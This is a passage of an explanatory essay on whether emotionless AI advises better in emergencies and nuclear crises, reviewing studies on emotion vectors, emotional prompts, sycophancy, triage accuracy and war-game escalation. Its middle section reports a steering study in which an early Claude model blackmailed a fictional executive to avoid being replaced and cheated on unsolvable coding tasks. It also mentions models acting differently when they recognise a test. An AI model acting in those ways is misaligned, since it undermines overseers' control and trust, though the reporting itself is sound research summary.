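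Even a perfect count would not settle the whole dispute, because some of it is about who should decide. Wilson holds that respect for humanity requires someone to accept responsibility for a decision to take a life, and to know and express their reasons. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical assessment of the debate between Arkin and his critics, concludes that the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. If robots killed half as many civilians as soldiers do, Arkin would be right about accuracy, but the objection about responsibility would remain. That objection doesn't show that people decide well, since someone with the right to make a decision can still make it badly.

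Decision support leaves the final choice to a person, but how far this avoids the objection depends on how that person uses the advice. A commander who approves every target on a machine's list is formally responsible for the deaths but may be unable to give a reason for any of them other than the list.

### Nuclear crises

A leader in a nuclear crisis may have minutes to judge what an enemy intends, and a mistake could kill millions. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises a 2024 paper in which the political scientists Holmes and Wheeler propose that AI offers an unemotional perspective and could help leaders work out an opponent's possible motives. They say it should complement human judgement, not replace it. A frightened president may mistake a defensive move for an attack, and an AI adviser that sets out both interpretations could be valuable. But it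 could also make matters worse if it describes the path to war so vividly that war seems likely.

An unemotional adviser may also change what the leader feels. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that anyone tasked with launching a nuclear weapon would feel less pressure if AI had supported the decision, and that this would probably make a launch more likely. The dread of launching a nuclear weapon is an integral emotion, so a leader who felt less of it would lose information about the stakes.

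RSIS gives the example of Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. His case supports Holmes and Wheeler's argument at least as well as it supports the value of emotion, because in the usual account he was the calm man on a submarine whose exhausted captain had lost his temper.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models, all since superseded, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose to give way or withdraw, though they sometimes reduced the violence. Two of them typically discussed nuclear weapons as a means to an end. The third, GPT-5.2, tried to limit its strikes to military targets but never expressed horror. King's College London's *King's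 study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives 95% as the figure for nuclear threats and describes actual use as less common, but it also quotes Payne giving 95% for use.

These results would be alarming in an adviser, but they don't show that a lack of fear caused the escalation. No people played the same games, and the models were playing a contest that one side would win. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its open-ended games against the other two models and lost them all. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75% of them. That resembles a person cracking under time pressure, but a perfectly calm player might have escalated too, because a deadline turns a slow defeat into a certain one.

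Models look less warlike when they advise on a single decision. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend responses to 76 kinds of crisis, with real countries as the main actors. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and no model recommended using them in more than 1.9% of its answers. Three models recommended nuclear threats or use more often when the prompt added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

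The models' advice was also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, changing the order of the options each time, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A president who consulted such a system twice in one night could get two different recommendations, even though the system had no emotions to sway it. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random, so an operator could probably make the answers more consistent, though not necessarily more sensible.

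Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those commitments cover who decides, but not whether the analysis the president receives is accurate or whether the president will question it.

### Why a patient is a poor model of a machine

Most of the patients in the coin game had lived with ordinary emotions until a stroke or surgery, and they could still draw on what they had learned in those years. The damage dulled some of their responses but did not remove all feeling. It sometimes affected other abilities too. Two of the 15 patients had severe memory loss, although leaving them out did not change the results. If Maia and McClelland are right about the Iowa game, the patients' trouble with that game may have had little to do with feeling.

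A dispatch program differs from these patients more than they differ from healthy people. It has no job or family to lose and no earlier emotional experience to draw on. If it misses a danger, the cause is more likely to be its training data, inputs or threshold than the lack of an emotional warning. The patients show that a decision-maker can know the facts and still choose badly, and that weaker emotional responses sometimes help, but they cannot show how often a given machine will be right.

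The comparison is harder to judge for language models because they learned from text by people who get frightened and angry, and may have picked up some of those people's emotional patterns. Researchers have begun to test this, in some cases by having models play the Iowa Gambling Task.

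## Are AI systems emotionally neutral?

Calling a machine unemotional may mean that it feels nothing, that it has no functional emotions, or that emotional content irrelevant to the decision doesn't affect its output. A functional emotion is an internal pattern that changes a system's behaviour as an emotion would change a person's, whether or not the system feels anything. One of these claims can be true while another is false. A program that ranked emergency text messages by their exclamation marks would have no feelings or functional emotions, but it would send help to a furious person with a sprained ankle before a calm one having a heart attack. An experienced nurse, who does have feelings, would probably prioritise the heart attack.

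Only the claim about output is directly relevant to advice. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could feel anything, but a dispatcher can decide whether to believe an alert without settling that question. Functional emotions matter indirectly, because irrelevant emotional content could affect the output through them.

### From alarms to language models

A bedside monitor that sounds when a patient's blood oxygen falls below 90% is emotionally neutral almost by design, because it applies one rule to one input, and nothing a relative shouts can change the reading. A classifier that estimates a patient's risk from heart rate, blood pressure and temperature is nearly as neutral. It doesn't take words as input, so emotion can affect its estimate only by changing the patient's body. Fear raises the heart rate, for example, so a frightened patient may get a somewhat higher risk score than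 a calm one with the same illness.

Language models are much more open to influence because they can respond to anything people write. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains why this might teach a model about emotion. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that tracks the writer's mood will predict the message better. Developers then train the model to play a character, usually a helpful assistant. They cannot specify what the character should do in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with patterns of human behaviour from its earlier training, including how people act when they are upset.

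### Emotion vectors in Claude

As a language model processes text, it produces intermediate numbers, called activations, from which it computes its output. Anthropic's researchers looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model the company has since replaced. They had the model write short stories in which characters experienced each of 171 emotions, such as "happy", "afraid", "brooding" and "proud". They then fed the stories back into the model, recorded the activations, and called the pattern characteristic of each emotion its "emotion vector". When they ran a large collection of other documents through the model, each vector was most active on passages clearly linked to its emotion.

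To check whether the vectors responded only to emotional vocabulary, the researchers wrote prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user says they have taken a dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for advice. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less so. The wording was no more fearful, so the vectors must have been responding to what the dose meant.

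This result doesn't count against the model's neutrality, because a dangerous dose is the most important fact in the message and a good adviser's reply should depend on it. The "afraid" vector worked here much like integral emotion in a person, since its cause was the danger the model had to advise on.

The researchers then used "steering", artificially strengthening or weakening a vector while the model is working, to test whether the vectors affect behaviour. In one test the model played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. The two vectors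 had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly.

Steering experiments show that these patterns can change a model's behavior, but not how often ordinary emotional text would do so, because a frightened caller cannot adjust a model's activations directly. The released version also rarely blackmailed anyone. However, weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more common, so reducing a fear-like pattern did not always improve behavior. Strengthening the "desperate" vector sometimes increased cheating while the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. A calm tone therefore does not show that the advice was unaffected by anything resembling emotion.

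A model can also register someone's terror without behaving as if it were terrified. Luo Lab, a neuroscience laboratory at Stanford, notes in *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, its summary of the study, that the model represented different characters' emotions separately. Anthropic found that the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the text at hand, not a lasting mood. That could be an advantage over a dispatcher at the end of a night shift, because a model normally starts each conversation without the text of the last one, and so without any incidental emotion in it.

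Similar patterns exist in much smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that steering worked in the expected direction in all nine open models it tested, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The effects in its tables are changes in activation, which show that the patterns exist but not whether they would make advice worse.

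### Giving a model an anxious story

Researchers had been trying to make language models anxious for several years before anyone mapped these vectors. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) gave a psychiatric anxiety questionnaire to twelve models and kept the six that answered consistently. They placed a short text before each question, either about something that causes anxiety or about a neutral fact. All six scored as more anxious after the anxious texts than after the neutral ones.

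The same study tested whether the texts changed the models' judgement. One question described a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber and asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. The models picked one of the two more often after an anxious text than with no text, but neutral texts increased biased answers about as much, so most of the increase may have come from putting any text before the question. Greater anxiety in the text was associated with slightly more bias, though not in GPT-4 or Claude-1.

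In 2025, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues followed this up in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, giving GPT-4 a different questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. The model averaged 30.8 with no added text, which would mean little or no anxiety in a person. It averaged 67.8 after first-person accounts of traumatic events, such as a car accident or an ambush, and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise followed those accounts.

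These are large changes in a model's questionnaire answers, but the study did not measure decisions. Each item, such as "I am tense", came straight after a 300-word account of somebody's trauma. A model trained to produce plausible continuations of text might agree with the item simply because the narrator would.

The Iowa Gambling Task, the card game that Damasio's patients played badly, is a better test because it measures choices. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran it on four fairly small open models. Each model first wrote a scene that would evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion, and the scene stayed in the conversation during the game. The researchers repeated each set-up 18 times and tried three ways of letting the models keep track of earlier rounds. On average, the emotional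 scenes had no significant effect on how well the models chose.

Anger had some effects in particular cases. When GPT-oss-20b did badly in the first 20 rounds, it was less likely to recover in the next 20 if it had started with an angry scene. Anger also made one version of Qwen2.5-7B settle on a single deck about 11 rounds earlier, but it made GPT-oss-20b settle later in the same set-up. Ho and colleagues compared many combinations of model and set-up, so a few differences would probably appear by chance. The lack of an average effect is the firmer result, at least for small models shown an emotional scene once, before the task.

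### The same question in an emotional voice

A frightened caller expresses fear while asking for help, rather than telling a story first. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to this by adding one emotional sentence, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!", to the start of questions from six standard tests. The added sentences expressed happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, and the questions stayed the same.

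Accuracy mostly changed little. On school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek's model got 94.97% right without an emotional sentence and 95.07% with a fearful one. Scores on multiple-choice questions from medical exams also barely moved, even when the user claimed to be "extremely" afraid. The results varied more on questions about social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

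Average accuracy can stay nearly the same while individual answers change. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini 949 diagnostic questions from one of these medical tests, without the multiple-choice options. Adding a sentence that conveyed urgency and anxiety lowered its accuracy only from 59.9% to 58.7%, but 13.6% of the answers changed between right and wrong. These figures imply that about 7 answers in 100 went from right to wrong and about 6 went from wrong to right. Some would probably have changed anyway, because the researchers used a setting that lets answers vary at random.

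Tone had larger effects when models judged how much care a patient needed. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models with ten physicians on written cases, asking whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite patients' messages in a more emphatic tone or a more uncertain and anxious one. The changes were small. In one emphatic version, a patient whose arms sometimes hurt after sneezing wrote that they "really" sometimes hurt.

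The fairest results come from cases where the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for the original and rewritten messages. In those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy about who needed to see a clinician fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient sounded uncertain. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy about who could manage at home fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the patient sounded emphatic. Because the cases were selected for the physicians' consistency, this comparison exaggerates the physicians' advantage over the models. It still shows that the models changed their recommendations in cases where the physicians saw no reason to.

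Most of the models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the messages often made this worse. In an emergency service, that would mean sending more ambulances to people who don't need one. But emotional wording can also stop a model from giving medical help. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that emotional context lowered accuracy on medical reasoning in five of six configurations of two models. Accuracy in the worst affected, a version of Llama, fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes referred people to crisis-support services instead of answering their medical question. If a distraught caller's husband has collapsed, she needs instructions for chest compressions, and he could die if she is given a helpline number instead.

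### Distressed users who want agreement

In *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) studied invented users who, unlike those above, were pushing for a particular answer. These users had already decided to do something rash, such as quitting a job to write full-time while earning $75 a month from essays. Each user asked the model to confirm that this was a good choice, then pushed back with "Just tell me it'll be fine."

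Emotional conversations tend to be longer, and length itself might make a model more agreeable. Shin and colleagues therefore presented the same facts in three ways: all at once without emotion, over several turns without emotion, and over several turns with expressions of burnout, loneliness or desperation. They ran each version of three scenarios six times on each of six commercial models, for a total of 324 conversations. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 to 100 for how strongly it encouraged the user to go ahead.

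The average was 12.2 when the facts came all at once, 18.6 when they came over several turns and 31.5 when the user was also distressed. The difference between the first two could have been due to chance, but the effect of distress was clear. It was statistically significant in five of the six models:

| Model | Several turns, no emotion | Several turns, distressed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
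| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

Paying for a company's best model did not guarantee steadier advice, since Gemini 3.1 Pro's advice changed the most. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. In one reply, it suggested that the user might want reassurance because they were exhausted, and declined to reassure them.

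The changes in score are more trustworthy than the scores themselves. A second AI judge found almost the same effect of distress, but two human coders who scored 72 of the replies gave scores about 24 points higher than the first judge's. Each model had only 18 conversations per condition, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

It is also debatable whether the users' distress was irrelevant. Burnout is a reason to leave a job, and a sensible friend might be more sympathetic to someone who says they can't hold on, but would still point out that $75 a month doesn't pay the rent. Because the study scores encouragement and warnings together, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from added kindness and how much from missing caution.

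*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, grew stronger in most of the models tested when the model had information about the user's emotional state. Often the models avoided evaluating the user's view rather than openly endorsing it. In an emergency, this could be as harmful as agreement, because a commander who asks whether a plan is sound and receives only sympathy may take the lack of an objection as approval.

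### What happens when the user is frightened

These findings differ partly because the tasks differed. Emotion had little average effect on exam questions and card games, where the right choice did not depend on what the user felt or wanted. It had more effect on open judgements about how much care a patient needs or whether a plan is wise, and when the user was hoping for a particular answer. But the type of task doesn't explain everything, because models given the same conversation also differed widely. Emotional context made some of them too cautious about medicine and others too encouraging about risky plans. An emergency service therefore couldn't correct for this by simply discounting a model's advice whenever a caller sounded upset.

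A frightened person's stated beliefs may affect a model more than their tone. In another part of their experiment, Li and colleagues added a sentence in which the user stated a belief that contradicted the model's usual answer. This lowered accuracy by nearly 11 points, from 59.9% to 49.2%, compared with about 1 point for urgency and anxiety. Stress can make people settle on an answer too soon, as Keinan's students did, so a model may receive a frightened person's premature conclusion along with the facts.

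Suppose the Vincennes had carried a language model as an adviser. If the model had taken the aircraft's altitude directly from the radar, the crew's fear could not have altered that figure. If it had relied on the crew's spoken reports, it would have been told, falsely, that the plane was descending. If an officer had announced an F-14 and asked the model to confirm it, that would have been the kind of pressure that Li and colleagues and Shin and colleagues found could change a model's answer. In the last two cases, the crew's stress would have affected the model's input even if the model had no emotions of its own.

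Agreement of this kind also makes advice less useful when it is most needed. In the earlier invented example, stressed dispatchers and the software disagreed on 150 of 1,000 decisions, and the software was right on 100 of those. Suppose the dispatchers now tell the software what they think, and it gives in on two fifths of the disagreements, whether it was right or wrong. That leaves 60 on which the software is right and 30 on which it is wrong, so the number of right decisions becomes

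800 + 60*r* − 30*w*.

Even a dispatcher who could always tell good advice from bad would now reach only 860 instead of 900. The software does less harm when it is wrong, but it also corrects fewer of the dispatcher's mistakes. The dispatcher might also take the software's agreement as independent confirmation, when it partly repeats the dispatcher's own judgment.

One possible remedy is to remove the emotion from a message before the model reads it. Li and colleagues tested a similar approach by having a language model rewrite 2,697 real patient messages as neutral clinical summaries. Models given the summaries suggested fewer and more plausible diagnoses, but they also missed more of the likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones. For a dispatcher, a shorter list is not worth missing a heart attack. The rewriting also removed patients' own guesses and irrelevant details, so the change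 in tone was not solely responsible for these results.

None of these studies tested a model during a live emergency, and newer models may behave differently. An emergency service could test a system before adopting it by giving it calm and panicked versions of the same facts, with and without the caller's guess. Clinicians would then need to judge which differences in its advice were justified, because a caller's panic is sometimes a symptom or a clue.

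## How accurate is AI on emergency decisions when it works alone?

A good language model now names the right diagnosis from a real emergency patient's written record more often than many doctors do. Models are less reliable at judging how urgently a patient needs care, and some still recommend that people with dangerous conditions wait. Whether the AI is accurate enough, which is the third premise, therefore depends on the task and the model.

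### Diagnosis from the record

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital to two senior doctors and to o1, a model that OpenAI released in December 2024 and has since replaced. The doctors and the model listed likely diagnoses at three points in each patient's stay, using only what the hospital had recorded by then. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing which were the model's. The table shows how often each list included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

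| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model was correct for 51 of them, and the two doctors were correct for 42 and 38. The model's lead was smallest at admission, when the most information was available.

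This lead is unlikely to come from the model's lack of fear, because the doctors were reading files with no patient in front of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), adds that the doctors were internal medicine specialists, not emergency physicians, and that the hospital later admitted every patient in the sample. The arrival notes included a nurse's presumptive diagnosis, so the model built on a person's judgement.

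Brodeur and colleagues point out that emergency decisions often go beyond diagnosis to whom to treat first, where to send patients and what to do immediately. In a separate test on written teaching cases, a preview version of o1 did not significantly outperform doctors at listing the diagnoses most dangerous to miss.

*Performance evaluation of large language models*, a Chinese study of 154 real cases from early 2025, found that AI had a similar lead over junior emergency physicians. DeepSeek-V3 got the main diagnosis right 90.0% of the time and GPT-4o 86.0%, compared with 77.5% for the physicians.

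### Deciding who goes first

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage rates a patient as less urgent than they are, and over-triage rates them as more urgent.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, had seven models triage 39,375 patients from a hospital in Thessaloniki. They used kappa to measure how well the models agreed with the urgency levels that 25 doctors had assigned when the patients arrived. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest at 0.467, closely followed by Gemini 2.5, while the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.176. That version also predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the doctors thought needed it.

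Those scores measure agreement with the doctors more than accuracy. The doctors' decisions counted as correct by definition, so a model would lose marks for detecting something a doctor had missed.

Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, compared GPT-5-mini's judgments with clinicians' ratings and with what later happened to the patients. They gave the model notes on two children at a time, drawn from 228,104 visits in California, and asked which child needed care more urgently. The model agreed with the clinicians' ratings on 73% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). It agreed on 96% of pairs when one child was rated at the most urgent level and the other at the least urgent, but on only 61% of pairs from the two most urgent levels, where a mistake could matter most.

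The model was at least as good as the clinicians' ratings at identifying children who would die within 30 days or spend longer in intensive care. It was less accurate at predicting admission (85% versus 91%). But clinicians wrote the notes after triage, so the model may have had information the triage nurse lacked.

AI models vary so much in accuracy that a result for one is weak evidence about another. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o matched physicians' ratings more often than nurses did (76.1% of children versus 53.1%), while Grok 3 matched them less often (47.0%).

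Some impressive results also come from very unusual samples. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model in Lille agreed with senior doctors on 90% of patients and far outperformed nurses. But only 657 of 73,236 visits had usable data, partly because the recordings came from a few volunteer nurses, who probably made them at less chaotic moments. Only four of those patients were in the most urgent category. The model had also probably memorised its training examples, since it was right on all of them but on only about half of the patients held back for testing. That test result is hard to reconcile with the reported 90%.

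### Accuracy or caution?

A model can miss fewer emergencies simply by raising more alarms. *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model* (Gulickx, Lokerman and colleagues, 2026) studied ambulance crews in the Netherlands, who decide whether an injured patient needs a specialist trauma centre. In the Utrecht region, crews took 272 of 920 severely injured patients to a less specialised hospital, an under-triage rate of 29.6%. The new model could reduce that to 8.7%, or about 80 patients.

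But this setting would send half of the less seriously injured patients to a trauma centre, compared with the 13.4% that crews sent. That is roughly 10,500 extra patients, or about 55 for each of the 192 patients it would redirect who needed to go there. A more moderate setting would redirect 136 patients who needed a trauma centre, and would send about 46 extra patients for each one. At both settings, the model sends more patients to trauma centres than the crews did. Crews would also miss fewer severe injuries if they were told to take every doubtful case to a trauma centre, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from better judgement.

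Ashour (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of models that predict which adults will deteriorate or need critical care. Given one patient who did and one who did not, the models would assign the higher risk to the right patient about 87% of the time. Hospitals must still decide how high a risk should move someone up the queue. Based on assumptions about that threshold, Ashour roughly projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Many hospitals would accept that trade if staff still took the alarms seriously.

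### Chatbots that tell people to wait

Nobody checks a chatbot's advice before a patient at home reads it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI was reporting about 40 million users a day, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested the chatbot on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. This much-discussed 52% failure rate comes from just four cases, which covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 failures. In a further 128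 answers about four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot never recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

The under-triage rate also depends on how researchers ask the question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one version of each of the four cases. With the original prompt, which required the models to choose one of four letters, they under-triaged 17% of the time. The rate was 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. It fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same reworded messages with a single letter.

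All the failed free-text answers recommended same-day care. Many told the patient to go to the emergency department if, for example, a glucose reading was high, and the scoring had no category for advice that depended on the patient's next message. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers did not agree that the asthma cases needed the emergency department immediately. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies. However, the asthma case without test results got a less urgent rating in most answers, whatever the format.

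Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and no reports of serious harm. The studies behind those rates covered between 126 and 877 assessments, so they could easily have missed a rare death.

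### Errors that need no emotion

An AI can make all of these mistakes without feeling panic. Some happen because a case differs from the examples a model learned from. The Dutch trauma model missed 5.0% of severe injuries in the region where Gulickx and colleagues developed it and 8.7% in a neighboring region, with the same rate of over-triage in both. Models usually do somewhat worse on new data, and they could do much worse when conditions change more, as in a chemical attack. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT Health did worst on the most and least urgent cases because its training data contained too few of them.

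A model can also fail because nobody gave it an important fact. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* tested GPT-5.2 on 1,000 simulated patients at the Hajj pilgrimage. Adding the conversation between patient and clinician reduced under-triage by 79.7%. The conversations were artificial and may have been tidier than real ones, but the result suggests that a model can perform much worse when given only a form. A nurse can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, even if nobody has written it down.

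Extra information can mislead a model too. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from a friend or relative playing down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without the remark. In one case of suicidal thoughts, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 answers, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

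Language models also make things up, which is known as hallucination. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* calls this a fundamental limitation of models that work from a prompt alone. In Thessaloniki, between 2.1% and 9.6% of a model's answers were unusable, some because they referred patients to clinics that didn't exist. Nedos and colleagues left these answers out of the models' results, which slightly inflates their scores. A made-up symptom could go unnoticed more easily than a made-up clinic, which a clerk would spot at once.

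The model's confidence is little help in finding such errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate its confidence, and 95.6% of the ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots under-triaged. Calm may even be a disadvantage here, because a worried colleague's hesitation warns others to check, and the chatbots gave no such warning in those 23 cases.

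A model can also learn people's biases from their past decisions. Clinicians tend to over-triage younger children and under-triage older ones. Narang and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-5-mini, even when they measured it against clinicians' own ratings. When the model compared a baby with a teenager, it correctly picked the more urgent patient 89% of the time if that was the baby, but only 52% if it was the teenager. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports an experiment with real records from two American hospitals. Researchers paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival but only one of whom later got worse. Across 221,556 tests, adding one stigmatising detail to a record moved some high-risk patients down the queue. A model can repeat such biases without feeling the contempt or impatience that people may have felt when they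 wrote the biased text.

### How much of the advantage is calm?

Software has several advantages over clinicians that have nothing to do with fear. It is fast (the Lille model took about a third of a second per patient), and it can draw on descriptions of far more diseases than one doctor will ever see. Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* reports that Adam Rodman, a researcher on the Boston study, expects models to be especially useful at triage, where patients often arrive with vague symptoms and a large, messy medical record. Doctors need time to read such a record whether or not they are afraid.

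Software may also be more consistent. In another of the Boston team's experiments, 553 clinicians' estimates of how likely a disease was varied much more than o1-preview's did when it answered the same questions 100 times. However, this compares hundreds of different people with one model answering repeatedly. Different models disagree a great deal, and a model that is consistently wrong about asthma will make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

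To find out how much calm contributes, researchers would need the same cases judged by calm people, stressed people and the AI. Call their accuracy *C*, *S* and *A*. The AI's lead over stressed people then splits into two parts:

*A* − *S* = (*A* − *C*) + (*C* − *S*).

The last part, *C* − *S*, is how much stress lowers people's accuracy, and it is the most an adviser could gain by being immune to stress. The rest comes from knowledge, speed or any other difference between the AI and a calm person.

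In LeBlanc's study, paramedics scored 58% on drug-dose calculations when calm and 43% after stress. A calculator with the right inputs should score close to 100%, about 57 points above the stressed paramedics. Stress accounts for 15 of those points, and the calculator's better arithmetic accounts for the other 42.

The split also matters when an AI is more accurate than stressed people but less accurate than calm ones. If, for example, the AI is right 77% of the time, stressed doctors 74% and calm doctors 80%, a calm doctor on a video link would give better advice than the AI. The argument for using the AI would then have to be its cost or availability.

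Almost no study has all three groups. The Boston doctors worked from files. The Thessaloniki doctors were working in a real emergency department, and Nedos and colleagues used their answers to mark the models. Neither study measured stress.

A good version of the experiment would randomly assign clinicians to judge real past cases either in a quiet room or during a demanding simulation, with the same information and time limit. It would score every judgment against what happened to the patient. A separate group with a shorter deadline but no other stressor would help distinguish the effects of fear from those of haste. The AI would also work from two sets of notes, one written by calm clinicians and one by stressed ones, because it usually depends on what people write down. The Dutch trauma model, for example, relies partly on which injuries the ambulance crew suspects.

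A cheaper study would compare quiet shifts with crowded ones. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of triage models, notes that human triage gets worse when too many patients arrive at once. If crowding really doesn't affect models, their advantage over humans should grow on crowded shifts. But those shifts may also bring different patients and more hastily written notes, which would make the results harder to interpret.

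### Simulated wars

Simulations of nuclear crises can measure what a model tends to do but not how often it is right, because nobody can rerun a crisis to see whether a different recommendation would have kept the peace. In medicine, by contrast, a doctor can find out whether a patient had lupus.

Results vary widely with the set-up. The models in Payne's games nearly always used nuclear weapons, while those tested by Jensen and colleagues hardly ever recommended using them. In an earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had older models run eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated to some degree, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

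These designs can show that a model can escalate a crisis without feeling fear, which refutes the idea that an unemotional adviser must be restrained. Researchers can also test what changes a model's behaviour by rerunning the same crisis with a deadline added or a sentence removed. The effect of the deadline on GPT-5.2 is therefore more informative than how often Payne's models used nuclear weapons overall.

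There are good reasons not to read any of these rates as forecasts. A model told to play the leader of a nuclear power may write what such a character would do in a thriller, where crises rarely end in compromise. It may also treat the exercise as a game, since no one dies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In a real government, a model's recommendation would also have to pass through officials before any launch.

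Comparing AI's decisions with people's would help in judging its accuracy, but few studies do so. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had more than a hundred national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models simulate the players. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. The study doesn't show whose decisions were better, because the experts were playing a game too.

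These objections don't show that the models are safe advisers. If a slight change in the scenario can make a cautious model aggressive, a government would need to know before a real crisis which way the model would behave, and no simulation can yet predict that.

### What ambulance crews want

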